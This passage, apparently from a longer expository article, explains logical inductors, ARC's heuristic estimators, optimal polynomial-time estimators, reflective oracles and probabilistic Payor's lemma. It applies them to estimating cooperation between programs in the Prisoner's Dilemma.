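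In games between programs, most of the uncertainty is logical. If neither A nor its opponent Z randomizes, the two programs determine whether Z cooperates. If Z randomizes, its code still determines the probability that it cooperates.

Ordinary probability theory cannot represent logical uncertainty. Coherence requires that if one statement implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. Let φ be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose it is true. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, so a coherent estimator must give φ at least the probability it gives "1 + 1 = 2". If φ is false, the same holds for its negation. A coherent estimator therefore has what philosophers call logical omniscience. It gives probability 1 to the correct value of every digit of π from the start, and exactly 0 or 1 to the cooperation of any Z that doesn't randomize.

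No algorithm can assign a probability to every statement while giving 1 to those Peano Arithmetic proves and 0 to those it refutes. Suppose an algorithm P did. We could write a program that runs P on the statement "this program cooperates", then defects if the answer is at least 1/2 and cooperates otherwise. The program always stops, so Peano Arithmetic proves or refutes the statement, and P gives it the wrong probability in either case.

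### Where the Dutch book asks too much

A set of bets that guarantees a loss, like the two tickets that cost 1.30 and paid 1, is called a Dutch book. Requiring an estimator never to accept one is a problem because the bettor may know logical facts that the estimator doesn't. Suppose P gives φ a probability of 0.1, which is sensible for a digit nobody has computed. If the digit is 7, a bettor who has computed it can pay P 0.10 for a ticket that is certain to pay 1. P loses in every logically possible case, so this is a Dutch book, even though there was nothing wrong with P's reasoning.

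Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosophers Ian Hacking and Ellery Eells with calling for a weaker standard, under which an estimator only has to avoid exploitation in practice. Their own version weakens the argument by limiting how much computing the bettors can do and disregarding any loss that stays below some fixed amount.

### Prices and traders

The setting is a market that runs forever, one day at a time, while a "deductive process" gradually releases theorems. By day n, for example, it might have released every theorem of Peano Arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Each day the estimator sets a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for every statement φ. A share in φ is worth 1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and the estimator has to buy and sell shares at its own prices.

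A trader is a program that produces a strategy for each day. The strategy gives the number of shares to buy or sell as a continuous function of the prices up to that day, so a small change in price can't cause a jump in the order. A trader is efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, notes that this particular notion of efficiency isn't crucial to the definition.

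On any given day, many statements have not yet been proved or disproved, so a trader's holdings have a range of possible values. Each way of labelling statements true or false that fits the theorems released so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not" gives one possible value. A trader *exploits* the prices if the possible values of its holdings, taken over all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit. An estimator meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader exploits its prices.

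Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate exploitation with an estimator that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 every day and a trader who buys one share a day. Suppose the proof is released on day 10.

| Day | Shares held | Total paid | Net value if the statement is false | Net value if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 9 | 4.50 | −4.50 | 4.50 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.00 | ruled out | 5.00 |
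| 100 | 100 | 50.00 | ruled out | 50.00 |

The trader never risks more than 4.50, and from day 10 its profit grows by 0.50 a day forever. An estimator that corrected its price on day 11 would have lost 5 and could still be a logical inductor.

A trader can also profit from statements that the axioms never prove or disprove. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader that buys ten shares of φ at 0.20 and ten of ψ at 0.30 pays 5. Once the process releases "φ or ψ", its shares are worth at least 10 under every remaining labelling. If the estimator keeps those prices, the trader can repeat this forever.

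### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm combines all the efficient traders into one and chooses prices that the combined trader can't exploit.

1. It lists every pair of a program and a time limit. A program that exceeds its limit, or produces something that isn't a strategy, counts as a trader that does nothing. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on this list.
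2. For each trader and each budget b = 1, 2, 3, …, it makes a copy of the trader and scales down the copy's trades so that it can never lose more than b.
3. It adds the trades of all the copies together, giving weight 2^(−k−b) to the copy of the kth trader with budget b. Only the first n traders take part on day n. If any trader on the list exploits the prices, so does the combined trader.
4. It searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−n) on day n, whichever statements turn out to be true. The gains over all days then add up to less than 1, so the combined trader doesn't exploit the prices, and neither does any trader on the list.

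The fourth step works only if suitable prices exist. The proof that they do starts with any set of prices and adjusts each one by adding the number of shares the combined trader would buy at those prices, or subtracting the number it would sell, while keeping the result between 0 and 1. For example, if the trader wants 0.6 − p shares of a statement at price p, the adjustment moves that statement's price to 0.6, where the trader wants none. The adjustment is continuous because the strategies are, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined trader buys only shares that cost 1 and sells only shares that cost 0, and it can't gain from either. The algorithm tries lists of fractions until it finds prices close enough to these.

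Continuity matters because some statements are about their own prices. A share of "the price of this statement today is below 0.50" is worth 1 if its price is below 0.50 and nothing otherwise. If a trader bought at every price below 0.50 and sold at every other price, no price would be stable. A continuous strategy that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do neither at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if each statement in a sequence is true exactly when its own price on day n is below p, the prices converge to p.

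### What the theorems give an agent

The other properties of logical inductors follow from the criterion alone. The proofs generally describe a trader that would exploit any prices lacking the property.

Suppose the price of "Z cooperates" kept swinging between less than 0.4 and more than 0.6. A trader could buy low and sell high, gaining at least 0.20 each time, so the price of every statement must settle to a limit. These limits are coherent, meaning that they are 1 for theorems and 0 for statements the axioms refute, and that they obey the usual rules for adding probabilities. An agent that could wait forever would therefore get ordinary probabilities. This is a modest achievement, at least for provable statements, because an estimator that answers 0 until it finds a proof and 1 afterwards also gets those right in the limit.

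FairBot needs a proof that each opponent cooperates, but a logical inductor can learn that opponents of a certain type cooperate and eventually give new ones a high probability of cooperating well before their proofs arrive. Suppose each opponent in a sequence Z₁, Z₂, … provably cooperates with A, but only after a calculation so long that the proof for Zₙ appears on some much later day f(n). If an efficient program can write down the statements "Zₙ cooperates with A", the price of the nth statement on day n converges to 1, however fast f grows. Otherwise, a trader could buy a share whenever the price was too low, wait for the proof, collect 1 and start again.

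A similar theorem covers logical relationships. If exactly one of several statements is provably true in each round of a sequence, the sum of their prices on day n converges to 1, even if nobody can yet tell which one is true. An agent relies on sums like this when it adds its estimates for the outcomes [5, 5] and [10, 0] to get the probability that its opponent cooperates.

Logical inductors are also calibrated. If infinitely many statements get prices near 0.8, and the proportion of them that are true converges, it converges to near 0.8. An estimator can fake calibration by giving 0.8 to some statements it has already proved, which raises the proportion. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger property for statements that the axioms prove or disprove. For any efficient rule that selects infinitely many of these statements, even one that uses the market prices, the average difference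 between price and truth value (1 for true, 0 for false) converges to 0 if it converges at all.

The average difference between the estimator's prices and the outcomes may not converge to 0. In one example, the statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all the statements in a block are true or false together, depending on a digit of π that is too hard to compute. A price of 0.5 is reasonable for each statement, but after a long block of true statements the average is far from 0. The average does converge to 0 if an efficient program can determine whether each selected statement is true before the estimator has to price the next one. An agent that plays similar opponents one after another, and learns the result each time, meets this condition.

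Some statements can be neither proved nor refuted, and a logical inductor's probability for such a statement converges to a limit strictly between 0 and 1. The simpler the statement is to write down, the further this limit must be from 0 and 1. If the axioms can't prove that the program N from the previous section runs forever, "N eventually stops" keeps a positive probability in the limit. An agent still needn't wait for N, because for any computable function f, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to "N stops within f(n) steps" converges to 0.

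Finally, a logical inductor's current estimates agree with what it expects its later estimates to be. For any sequence of statements that an efficient program can write down, the price on day n and the price expected for a chosen later day become arbitrarily close as n grows. If an agent could foresee that it would raise its estimate of Z's cooperation to 0.9, its estimate would already be near 0.9. Roughly, the probability of a statement, given that its later price will be above 0.95, is at least about 0.95, even if its current price is low. An agent with little time can therefore rely on what it would conclude with more time. The exact theorem blurs the 0.95 threshold slightly to allow for statements about their own later prices.

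### A single game

All of these theorems concern the long run. When a price converges to 1, there is a day after which the error stays below 0.01, but the theorems don't specify when that day comes. The agent in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma consults its estimator only once, possibly long before that day.

This gap allows LaVictoire's cheat. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on any finite number of days, and give the example of setting every price on day 23 to 0. Someone could likewise write BlueEyedBot's estimates into the first billion days and run the real algorithm after that. This estimator would meet the criterion and have all the properties above, but an agent that consults it in the first billion days would behave exactly like BlueEyedBot.

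Requiring everyone to use the algorithm would prevent this, but its designer would keep some influence, as with any public estimator, because the designer chooses the order of the traders and the weights in the third step give those at the top of the list the most influence. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Its inventors say it makes poor use of its computing resources, has weak bounds on how fast it converges, and doesn't identify which questions are worth thinking about.

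### Estimates based on arguments

A logical inductor has to discover patterns itself. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) instead studies estimators that only weigh the arguments they are given. Its "heuristic estimator" G takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π, and returns an estimate G(Y | Π). ARC compares G to a program that checks proofs, but G must also accept arguments that fall short of proof. If an argument proves that Y lies between two bounds, the estimate must lie between them too.

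ARC's example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. With no arguments, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so G should return 20 × 4.5 = 90. Given an argument that computes the first digit, which is 5, G should return 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. Adding an argument that computes the second digit, which is 4, should bring the estimate back to 90. Given arguments for all twenty digits, G should return the exact sum.

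An agent could use G in a game by letting Y be 1 if Z cooperates and 0 otherwise, and giving G analyses of Z's code as arguments. Whoever selects the arguments can influence the estimate. Using G this way might help with opponents that defeat FairBot. ARC believes that tight proofs about interesting behaviour in large neural networks are out of reach, but hopes that short heuristic arguments about it exist.

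What should we require of G? In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, ARC proposes that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If G could tell that its estimate was too low, it should already have raised it. ARC's first attempt to make this precise is a property called iterated estimation. For any set of arguments Π and any smaller set Π′ taken from it,

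G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′).

In the example, an estimator that has seen only the first digit should expect its estimate after seeing the second digit to be 90.5, the same as its current estimate.

Iterated estimation doesn't catch every predictable error. Let d be the sixth digit of √101. After seeing d, a sound estimator returns 85.5 + d. Suppose G overreacts and returns 81 + 2d instead. Since d averages 4.5, G expects beforehand to return 90, which matches its estimate at that point, so it passes. But its error averages 4.5 − d, which anyone who has seen d can predict. ARC's second property, error orthogonality, requires that

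G( (Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂ ) = 0

for all expressions X and Y and all sets Π₁ and Π₂ taken from Π. In words, G must expect no correlation between its error and any estimate it could make from the arguments it has used. If X is the digit d, the product for the overreacting estimator averages −8.25 instead of 0, so it fails.

Both properties apply G to its own estimates. An estimator that returns 0 for everything satisfies both, and only the requirement to respect proofs rules it out. ARC therefore tried replacing the outer G with a true average over some distribution of expressions. The simplest property of this kind is that Y − G(Y | Π) averages 0. ARC tested these accuracy properties on the problems of estimating the expected product of jointly normal random variables and the permanent of a matrix, a sum similar to the determinant. It met obstacles in both cases, even with a small,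 simple set of arguments, and rejected accuracy as the right way to state the principle.

How to state the principle correctly is still an open question. ARC's earlier paper *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* raised a larger question, also still open, of whether any efficient estimator captures the intuitively valid ways of reasoning from arguments. Logical inductors are known to exist, but they are impractical.

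### The smallest average error

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed a third criterion in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016). They start with a probability distribution over questions for each size k, and a function f that gives the right answer to each question x. The mean squared error of an estimator P is the average of (P(x) − f(x))². P is optimal if it runs in polynomial time and no other polynomial-time estimator reduces this error by more than an amount that vanishes as k grows.

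An efficient algorithm can't predict the errors of an estimator like this. Suppose P's error is correlated with an efficiently computable quantity S(x). Let c be the average of (P − f) × S, and s the average of S². Adding t × S to P's estimates changes the mean squared error by 2tc + t²s, so choosing t = −c/s lowers it by c²/s. If P is optimal, this improvement must vanish, so c must vanish too when S is bounded. This resembles ARC's error orthogonality, with a true average in place of the outer G.

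Kosoy and Appel prove that optimal estimators exist in some settings, including ones where an efficient procedure can generate sample questions with their answers for an estimator to learn from. However, the criterion needs a distribution of questions, and it isn't obvious where that distribution should come from in a tournament of programs. Like the logical induction theorems, the criterion also allows a large error in any single game, because one error may have little effect on the average and the comparison only matters as k grows.

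### Would these criteria catch a biased estimator?

We can test all three criteria on an estimator that reads a blue or brown mark in the opponent's code. Suppose it meets an endless series of brown programs that always cooperate, and assigns a probability of 0.20 to each one cooperating. A trader can buy a share in a program's cooperation for 0.20, collect 1 when the cooperation is proved, and repeat this with the next program. The trader makes 0.80 each time and never risks more than 0.20, so the estimator isn't a logical inductor. This is still true if the mark is hidden in a pointless calculation, as long as an efficient program can find it, because the trader can find it too.

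For the other two criteria, suppose that half of all programs are blue and half are brown, and that half of each colour cooperate. The biased estimator gives 1 to every blue program and 0 to every brown one. It is wrong half the time, so its mean squared error is 1/2. An estimator that always gives 1/2 has a mean squared error of 1/4, so the biased one isn't optimal. But if the share of brown programs tended to zero as k grew, an estimator could be wrong about all of them and still be optimal.

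When the two colours are equally common, ARC's simplest accuracy property doesn't detect the bias, because Y − G averages −1/2 for blue programs and +1/2 for brown ones, which gives 0 overall. Multiplying each error by 1 for a blue program and 0 for a brown one before averaging gives −1/4, which reveals the bias. The properties that test G against its own estimates are weaker. An estimator that underestimates brown programs may also give low estimates of its later estimates for them, and it can then satisfy these properties until someone supplies a proof that a particular brown program cooperates.

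All of these tests detect false estimates, but A's estimate for the brown program B in the previous section was self-fulfilling. "B cooperates" is true exactly when its price is at least A's threshold of 1/2, so 0 and 1 are both correct prices. Traders profit from a difference between price and truth, and neither of these prices differs from the truth. When the statement was true only at *low* prices, the market pushed the price toward the threshold. Here, traders who understand the statement sell below the threshold and buy above it, so the price stays at whichever end it starts. The algorithm for logical induction accepts the first suitable prices its search finds, so the order of the search could determine whether A and B get 2 each or 5 each.

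P also passes ARC's accuracy tests, because its error is 0 and stays 0 whatever we multiply it by. Kosoy and Appel's criterion compares P with other estimators, but it scores them all against what B did when A was using P. Suppose that P gives 0 and a rival gives 1. B defected, so P's error is 0 and the rival's is 1, although the rival would have been right if A had used it. The score doesn't include the extra 3 that each player would then have earned.

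## Can an estimator predict agents that consult it?

A's estimate of B had two correct values, 0 and 1, but for some agents there is no correct value. If an agent asks for a prediction of its own action and then does the opposite, any yes-or-no prediction will be wrong. The agent can ask about itself because, by a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene, a programmer can write a program that has access to its own source code.

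The earlier argument that no algorithm can be right about every provable statement used a similar program. Extra computing power doesn't remove the problem, because the argument doesn't depend on how the predictor reaches its answer. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers players with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can always determine whether an ordinary program will stop. A player with this device can predict any ordinary program, but in general it can't predict another player with the device.

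Game theorists knew about this obstacle long before program tournaments. In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) imagined players that are Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and that exchange complete descriptions of themselves before the game. A machine can use such a description to work out what its opponent will do, but if each machine runs the other, neither finishes. In a passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote, Binmore wrote that a machine cannot "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game".

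Running time isn't the only obstacle, as matching pennies shows. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose neither program randomizes and each predicts the other perfectly. If the first plays heads, the second plays tails, but then the first should have played tails, and the second should have played heads. No pair of definite choices is consistent with perfect prediction on both sides.

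### Random answers at the threshold

Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the contradiction by letting the predictor answer some questions at random. Their *reflective oracle* O takes a program M, which returns 0 or 1, and a fraction p between 0 and 1. The query O(M, p) is whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. M may use randomness and may call O.

- If M returns 1 with a probability above p, the oracle answers 1.
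- If the probability is below p, it answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any odds.

Each call is independent, even when a program repeats the same query.

The contrary agent now has a consistent prediction. Let M call O(M, 1/2) and return the opposite of the answer, and let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1. M then returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were above 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer 1, so 1 − x would be 0, a contradiction. If 1 − x were below 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer 0, so 1 − x would be 1, which is also a contradiction. So x must be 1/2. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also works through this example and concludes that every reflective oracle must answer this query with a fair coin toss.

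An agent can use the oracle to estimate a probability by binary search. To estimate the probability that Z cooperates, it first asks whether that probability is above 1/2. If the oracle answers 1, the agent asks about 3/4, and otherwise about 1/4. Each query halves the remaining range, so ten queries narrow it to a width of 1/1024. If a query asks about the exact probability, the oracle answers randomly, but either answer leaves the true value at the edge of the remaining range. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) explains that this randomness prevents the contradiction because no program can determine the probability exactly.

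An ordinary program that tosses coins can't replace the oracle. Suppose a program R always finished and followed the three rules. Another program could calculate how often R gives each answer, to any desired accuracy, by running R on more and more sequences of coin tosses. A contrary program could therefore find R's more likely answer about itself and do the opposite. Because it would toss no coins of its own, it would return 1 with probability 0 or 1, never 1/2, so R would have to give a definite answer, and that answer would be wrong. A program can't calculate a reflective oracle's probabilities this way, because repeated calls give it only a random sample of answers.

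Reflective oracles are therefore not computable, but Wyeth and colleagues restate a theorem that at least one is limit-computable. This means an algorithm can produce a series of approximations that converge to that oracle's probabilities, though it can't compute how close any given approximation is.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

The proof treats the oracle as a solution to a set of equations. Fallenstein and colleagues define two infinite tables. The "query" table lists the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each question (M, p), and the "eval" table lists the probability that each program M returns 1. The tables depend on each other, and the following procedure updates both.

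1. For each question (M, p), compare eval(M) with p. The new query entry is 1 if eval(M) is larger and 0 if it is smaller. If they are equal, any number from 0 to 1 is acceptable.
2. For each program M, look at its first step. If M halts, the new eval entry is its output. If M makes an ordinary calculation, the entry is the old eval of the program that remains.
3. If M's first step is a coin toss, average the old eval entries of the two programs that could remain, weighted by the odds. If it calls the oracle, do the same with the old query entry as the odds.

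A fixed point is a pair of tables that this procedure can return unchanged, and it describes a reflective oracle. Repeating the procedure may never reach one. For the contrary program, if the query entry starts at 1 and the eval entry at 0, the pairs cycle through (1, 0), (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and never reach the only fixed point, (1/2, 1/2).

Brouwer's theorem guaranteed suitable prices for a logical inductor, but it applies only to continuous functions, and here the query entries jump from 0 to 1. Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which allows a procedure to have a set of acceptable results instead of a single one. The set must never be empty and must contain every average of its members, and acceptable results must remain acceptable in the limit. The query entries meet these conditions because any value from 0 to 1 is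 acceptable at the threshold. The contrary program shows that the proof would have to fail if the rule required a definite answer there.

If the list of questions is finite, and the programs on it ask only questions from the list and only a limited number of times, Fallenstein and colleagues can construct an ordinary game whose Nash equilibria give the oracle's answers. With n questions and at most B calls per program, the game has n(2B + 1) players, so the contrary program, with one question and one call, needs three. The main player chooses the oracle's answer. If it chooses 1, its payoff is the probability that M returns 1, and if it chooses 0, its payoff is p. The other two play a variant of matching pennies in which, at equilibrium, one of them chooses 1 with the same probability as the main player. M receives that player's choice as the oracle's answer. A tournament of finitely many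 such programs could calculate its estimates with any algorithm for finding Nash equilibria.

A stronger version of the theorem covers programs that may run forever. The oracle acts as though M returned 1 with some probability that is at least M's true chance of returning 1 and at most its chance of not returning 0. For the program N, which never acts, any probability from 0 to 1 meets this condition. Wyeth and colleagues note that an oracle can assign different probabilities to programs that behave identically. For example, a reflective oracle could assign 0.9 to the cooperation of a blue program that runs forever and 0.1 to that of a brown one.

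### From the oracle to Nash equilibrium

Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build agents that maximize expected utility. Each agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and utilities scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It needs to know which action is better, but the oracle answers only questions about probabilities. So they define a program E that works out u(1) and u(0), the utilities of the two actions, and returns 1 with probability

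(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2.

On average this is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent only calls O(E, 1/2) and takes the action the oracle returns. It treats the other players as part of its environment and evaluates each action by what it would cause, holding their choices fixed.

In matching pennies, let 1 stand for heads, and let h₁ and h₂ be the two players' probabilities of playing heads. The first player's expected utility is h₂ for heads and 1 − h₂ for tails, so its program E₁ returns 1 with probability h₂. The second player wants the coins to differ, so its program E₂ returns 1 with probability 1 − h₁.

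1. Suppose h₂ is above 1/2. The first player then always plays heads, so E₂ returns 1 with probability 0 and the second player always plays tails. That makes h₂ equal to 0, a contradiction.
2. Suppose h₂ is below 1/2. The first player always plays tails and the second always plays heads, so h₂ is 1, another contradiction.
3. So h₂ is 1/2. The second player can randomize only if E₂'s probability is exactly at the threshold, which means that h₁ is 1/2 as well.

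Neither player's action-choosing program tosses a coin. The randomness comes entirely from the oracle's answers at the threshold.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove in general that if all the players in a game use this rule, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective on the questions they ask. Every Nash equilibrium of the game also comes from some reflective oracle. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. With our payoffs divided by 10 and an estimate p of the opponent's cooperation, E returns 1 for "cooperate" with probability 0.4 − 0.15p, which is always below 1/2. Agents need a different rule for using the estimates if they are to cooperate with each other.

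### How many fixed points are there?

LaVictoire cited reflective oracles when he explained his hope for a unique fixed point. Their existence theorem guarantees at least one fixed point but not uniqueness, since a game with several Nash equilibria has several corresponding reflective oracles. Even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has only one equilibrium, the number of fixed points depends on the rule the players follow. Suppose two copies of an agent play each other, x and y are their probabilities of cooperating, and their estimates are accurate.

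| Rule for an estimate p | Fixed points | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with probability p | Every x = y from 0 to 1 | From 2 to 5 |
| Cooperate if p is above 1/2, defect if it is below | Both 0, both 1, or both 1/2 | 2, 5 or 4.25 |
| NicerBot: cooperate with probability p + 0.05, up to a maximum of 1 | Both 1 | 5 |

The copying rule requires only that x = y, so any shared value is a fixed point. The threshold rule has the same two fixed points that A and B had, and a third at 1/2 because the oracle may answer randomly there. If the agents could read the estimate exactly and always cooperated at 1/2, only the first two would remain.

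With NicerBot's margin, full cooperation is the only fixed point. Suppose x is below 1. Then x = y + 0.05, so y is less than x and therefore also below 1. But then y = x + 0.05, so y is greater than x, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for any positive margin ε.

A variant of NicerBot cooperates with probability ε and otherwise cooperates with the probability it estimates for its opponent, so that x = ε + (1 − ε)y. This is Oesterheld's εGroundedFairBot with an oracle query in place of a simulation. When two copies play each other, each player's probability of defecting is 1 − ε times the other's, so both probabilities are 0 and the copies always cooperate. Against DefectBot, it cooperates with probability ε and has an expected payoff slightly below 2.

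This version suggests a restriction that would give LaVictoire his unique fixed point in a game between two players with two actions each. Neither player's probability may ever change by more than its estimate does, and one player's may change by at most some fixed fraction of the change in its estimate, such as 95%. There could not then be two different fixed points, because the distance between them would have to be smaller than itself. But the restriction excludes every agent that jumps from one action to another at a threshold. These include UncertainBot, which switched from defecting to cooperating at 5/8, and, in general, agents that maximize expected utility.

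NicerBot's good result also depends on its opponent. Suppose NicerBot's margin is 0.05 and the opponent cooperates with a probability 0.04 below its estimate of NicerBot's probability of cooperating. At the only fixed point, NicerBot always cooperates and the opponent cooperates with probability 0.96, which earns the opponent 5.2. If the opponent goes 0.06 below its estimate instead, it always defects, NicerBot cooperates with probability 0.05, and the opponent earns 2.4. An opponent that knows the margin can therefore go almost that far below its estimate without making cooperation collapse.

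When there are several fixed points, one of them has to be selected. Wyeth and colleagues describe the reflective oracle as selecting a fixed point that all the players know. The oracle's designer, like whoever writes a public estimator, can therefore select mutual cooperation for two blue copies of the threshold agent and mutual defection for two brown ones. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one can set the answers to some questions in advance and still find consistent answers to all the others. The answers about the blue and brown copies are consistent among themselves, so the result is still a reflective oracle, even though it discriminates by colour.

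We could require the oracle to select a fixed point that is Pareto optimal for the players. Two players who both use the copying rule, or both use the threshold rule, would then always cooperate. But the requirement has to specify who counts as a player. Suppose a jailer wants the prisoners to serve as much time as possible but has no influence on the game. Any change that helps both prisoners makes the jailer worse off, so if the jailer counts, mutual defection is Pareto optimal too. The oracle can also select only from the fixed points that the players' rules allow. For expected-utility maximizers in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only fixed point is mutual defection, so no choice of oracle can improve the outcome.

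### Predictions that contain predictions

In *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, Scott Garrabrant raised three objections to NicerBot. It isn't a best response to itself, as the earlier calculation with 5.25 showed. There is no obvious way to extend it to a program like PrudentBot, which exploits CooperateBot. And NicerBot doesn't look like something a general decision theory would produce, since its margin is a number the programmer adds.

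His alternative gives each player a single sample instead of a probability. If the opponent cooperates with probability 0.7, the player sees C with probability 0.7 and D with probability 0.3. The player also sees the prediction that the opponent had when it made that choice, which contains an earlier prediction, and so on, forming a string of letters. For example, a string that begins CD means that the opponent cooperates even though it predicted that the player would defect.

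A string may also be empty, and the players' responses to empty strings determine which fixed point they reach. To work out a game, we pick a player at random and give it an empty prediction, and it outputs a letter. The other player receives this letter as its prediction and outputs another. The first player then receives both letters, with the latest one first, and the process continues forever. The long-run frequencies of the letters give the probabilities of cooperation.

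ProbabilisticFairBot outputs C when its string is empty and otherwise copies the first letter. Two ProbabilisticFairBots playing each other produce CCCC… and always cooperate. If they responded to an empty string with D, they would produce DDDD… instead. Because ProbabilisticFairBot copies a sample of its opponent's behaviour, it is never more likely to cooperate than its opponent is, and it needs no margin.

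ProbabilisticPrudentBot outputs D if its string has at most one letter and C if the string has two or three. For longer strings, it outputs D if the string begins with CDC or is exactly CCCD or CCCDC, and otherwise copies the first letter. The table shows what happens when it goes first.

| Opponent | Letters produced | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| Itself | DDCCCCCC… | Both cooperate |
| ProbabilisticFairBot | DDCCCCCC… | Both cooperate |
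| CooperateBot | DCCCDCDCDC… | ProbabilisticPrudentBot defects, CooperateBot cooperates |

The string CDC indicates an opponent that cooperates even though it expects defection. PrudentBot had to check how its opponent treats DefectBot to learn this, whereas ProbabilisticPrudentBot learns it from the opponent's own prediction. LaVictoire's definition doesn't allow this, because a fair agent can query the outcomes of games but not the predictions behind them.

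Garrabrant calls the post very hand-wavy. He expects the long-run frequencies to converge but doesn't prove it, and he doesn't know whether Nash equilibria between such strategies exist in games other than the Prisoner's Dilemma. He also leaves the link to logical inductors as an open problem.

Commenters found two further difficulties. Garrabrant considers strategies that look at only a limited number of letters, but one commenter showed that the results of these strategies can be impossible to compute. For example, a player could cooperate if a given program stops in fewer steps than the number of letters in its string, and defect otherwise. If the program stops, the player only has to count that many letters, and if it never stops, the player always defects. The strategy is limited in both cases, but knowing its long-run behaviour would tell us whether the program stops.

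The other difficulty is that real agents would have no device to supply the strings and would have to calculate the predictions themselves. An opponent could behave like ProbabilisticFairBot on every finite string but defect on the infinite string of the actual game. To rule this out, each player would need a proof that the other follows the framework. Two players could reach such proofs with an argument like the one for two FairBots, but the commenter observed that they might as well use that argument to cooperate directly.

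### A lemma for probabilities

The argument from Löb's theorem fails when "probably true" replaces "provable". Suppose an agent gives x a probability of 0.01 and knows this. It can be certain of the statement "if my probability for x is above 0.9, then x is true", because the "if" part is false. If Löb's theorem applied, the agent would then have to believe x. The argument fails partly because uncertainty adds up. An agent that gives more than 0.9 to both "x implies y" and x might give y only slightly more than 0.8.

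Demski (2023), in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, argues that Payor's lemma still holds after the change because it needs weaker assumptions. Here □ₚx means "the probability of x is above p", where p is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Demski assumes two rules. If x is provable, then it is provable that x has probability 1. If "x implies y" is provable, then it is provable that y is at least as probable as x. The lemma states that if "□ₚ(□ₚx → x) → x" is provable, then x is provable.

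1. By ordinary logic, x implies □ₚx → x.
2. By the rule about implications, □ₚx implies □ₚ(□ₚx → x).
3. By the assumption, □ₚ(□ₚx → x) implies x. Combining this with step 2 proves □ₚx → x.
4. A provable statement has probability 1, so □ₚ(□ₚx → x) is provable too.
5. Applying the assumption again proves x.

Step 2 uses an implication that is itself provable, so the agent loses no confidence on the way.

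The lemma gives a rule for cooperation among agents that require different degrees of confidence. Kumar (2023), in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, lets x be the statement that everyone cooperates. Suppose three agents have thresholds of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and each cooperates if it gives the statement □₀.₉x → x a probability above its own threshold. A probability above 0.9 satisfies all three, so the lemma's assumption holds with p = 0.9, and everyone provably cooperates.

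A comment on Kumar's post extends this to unreliable agents, which cooperate only with some probability when their condition is met. If each of three agents cooperates with a probability above 0.9, all three cooperate with a probability above 0.7. The conclusion is weaker, though, because it establishes only that the agents' estimated probability of cooperation is high, which is useful if their estimates are good.

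None of these results is settled. Demski began his post by asking whether the result was too good to be true and inviting readers to check the mathematics. His two rules are consistent on their own, but only because giving every statement a probability of 1 satisfies both. He wasn't sure they remain consistent once the other axioms of probability are added, since the logic contains statements about its own probabilities. Kumar proposed to solve this with a system by Paul Christiano that is known to be consistent. Demski replied that Kumar's version relies on a false assumption. In Christiano's system, the sentence "this sentence has a probability below 1" gets probability 1 although it is neither true nor provable. In 2024, Kumar added a note saying that his post's framing was somewhat confused and shouldn't be taken literally, though he stood by some of its core intuitions.

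A draft that its author describes as very unpolished and likely wrong in places applies the same idea to reflective oracles. We can test a simple version by looking for its fixed points. Let x now mean that two agents both cooperate. Each agent cooperates if the statement "if the oracle puts x above 0.9, then x" has a probability above 0.8. Let c be the probability of x.

- If c is below 0.9, the oracle doesn't put x above 0.9, so the statement is automatically true. Both agents cooperate, which makes c equal to 1, a contradiction.
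- If c is at least 0.9 but below 1, the statement is true with a probability of at least 0.9. Both agents cooperate again, with the same contradiction.
- If c is 1, the statement is true and both agents cooperate, as predicted.

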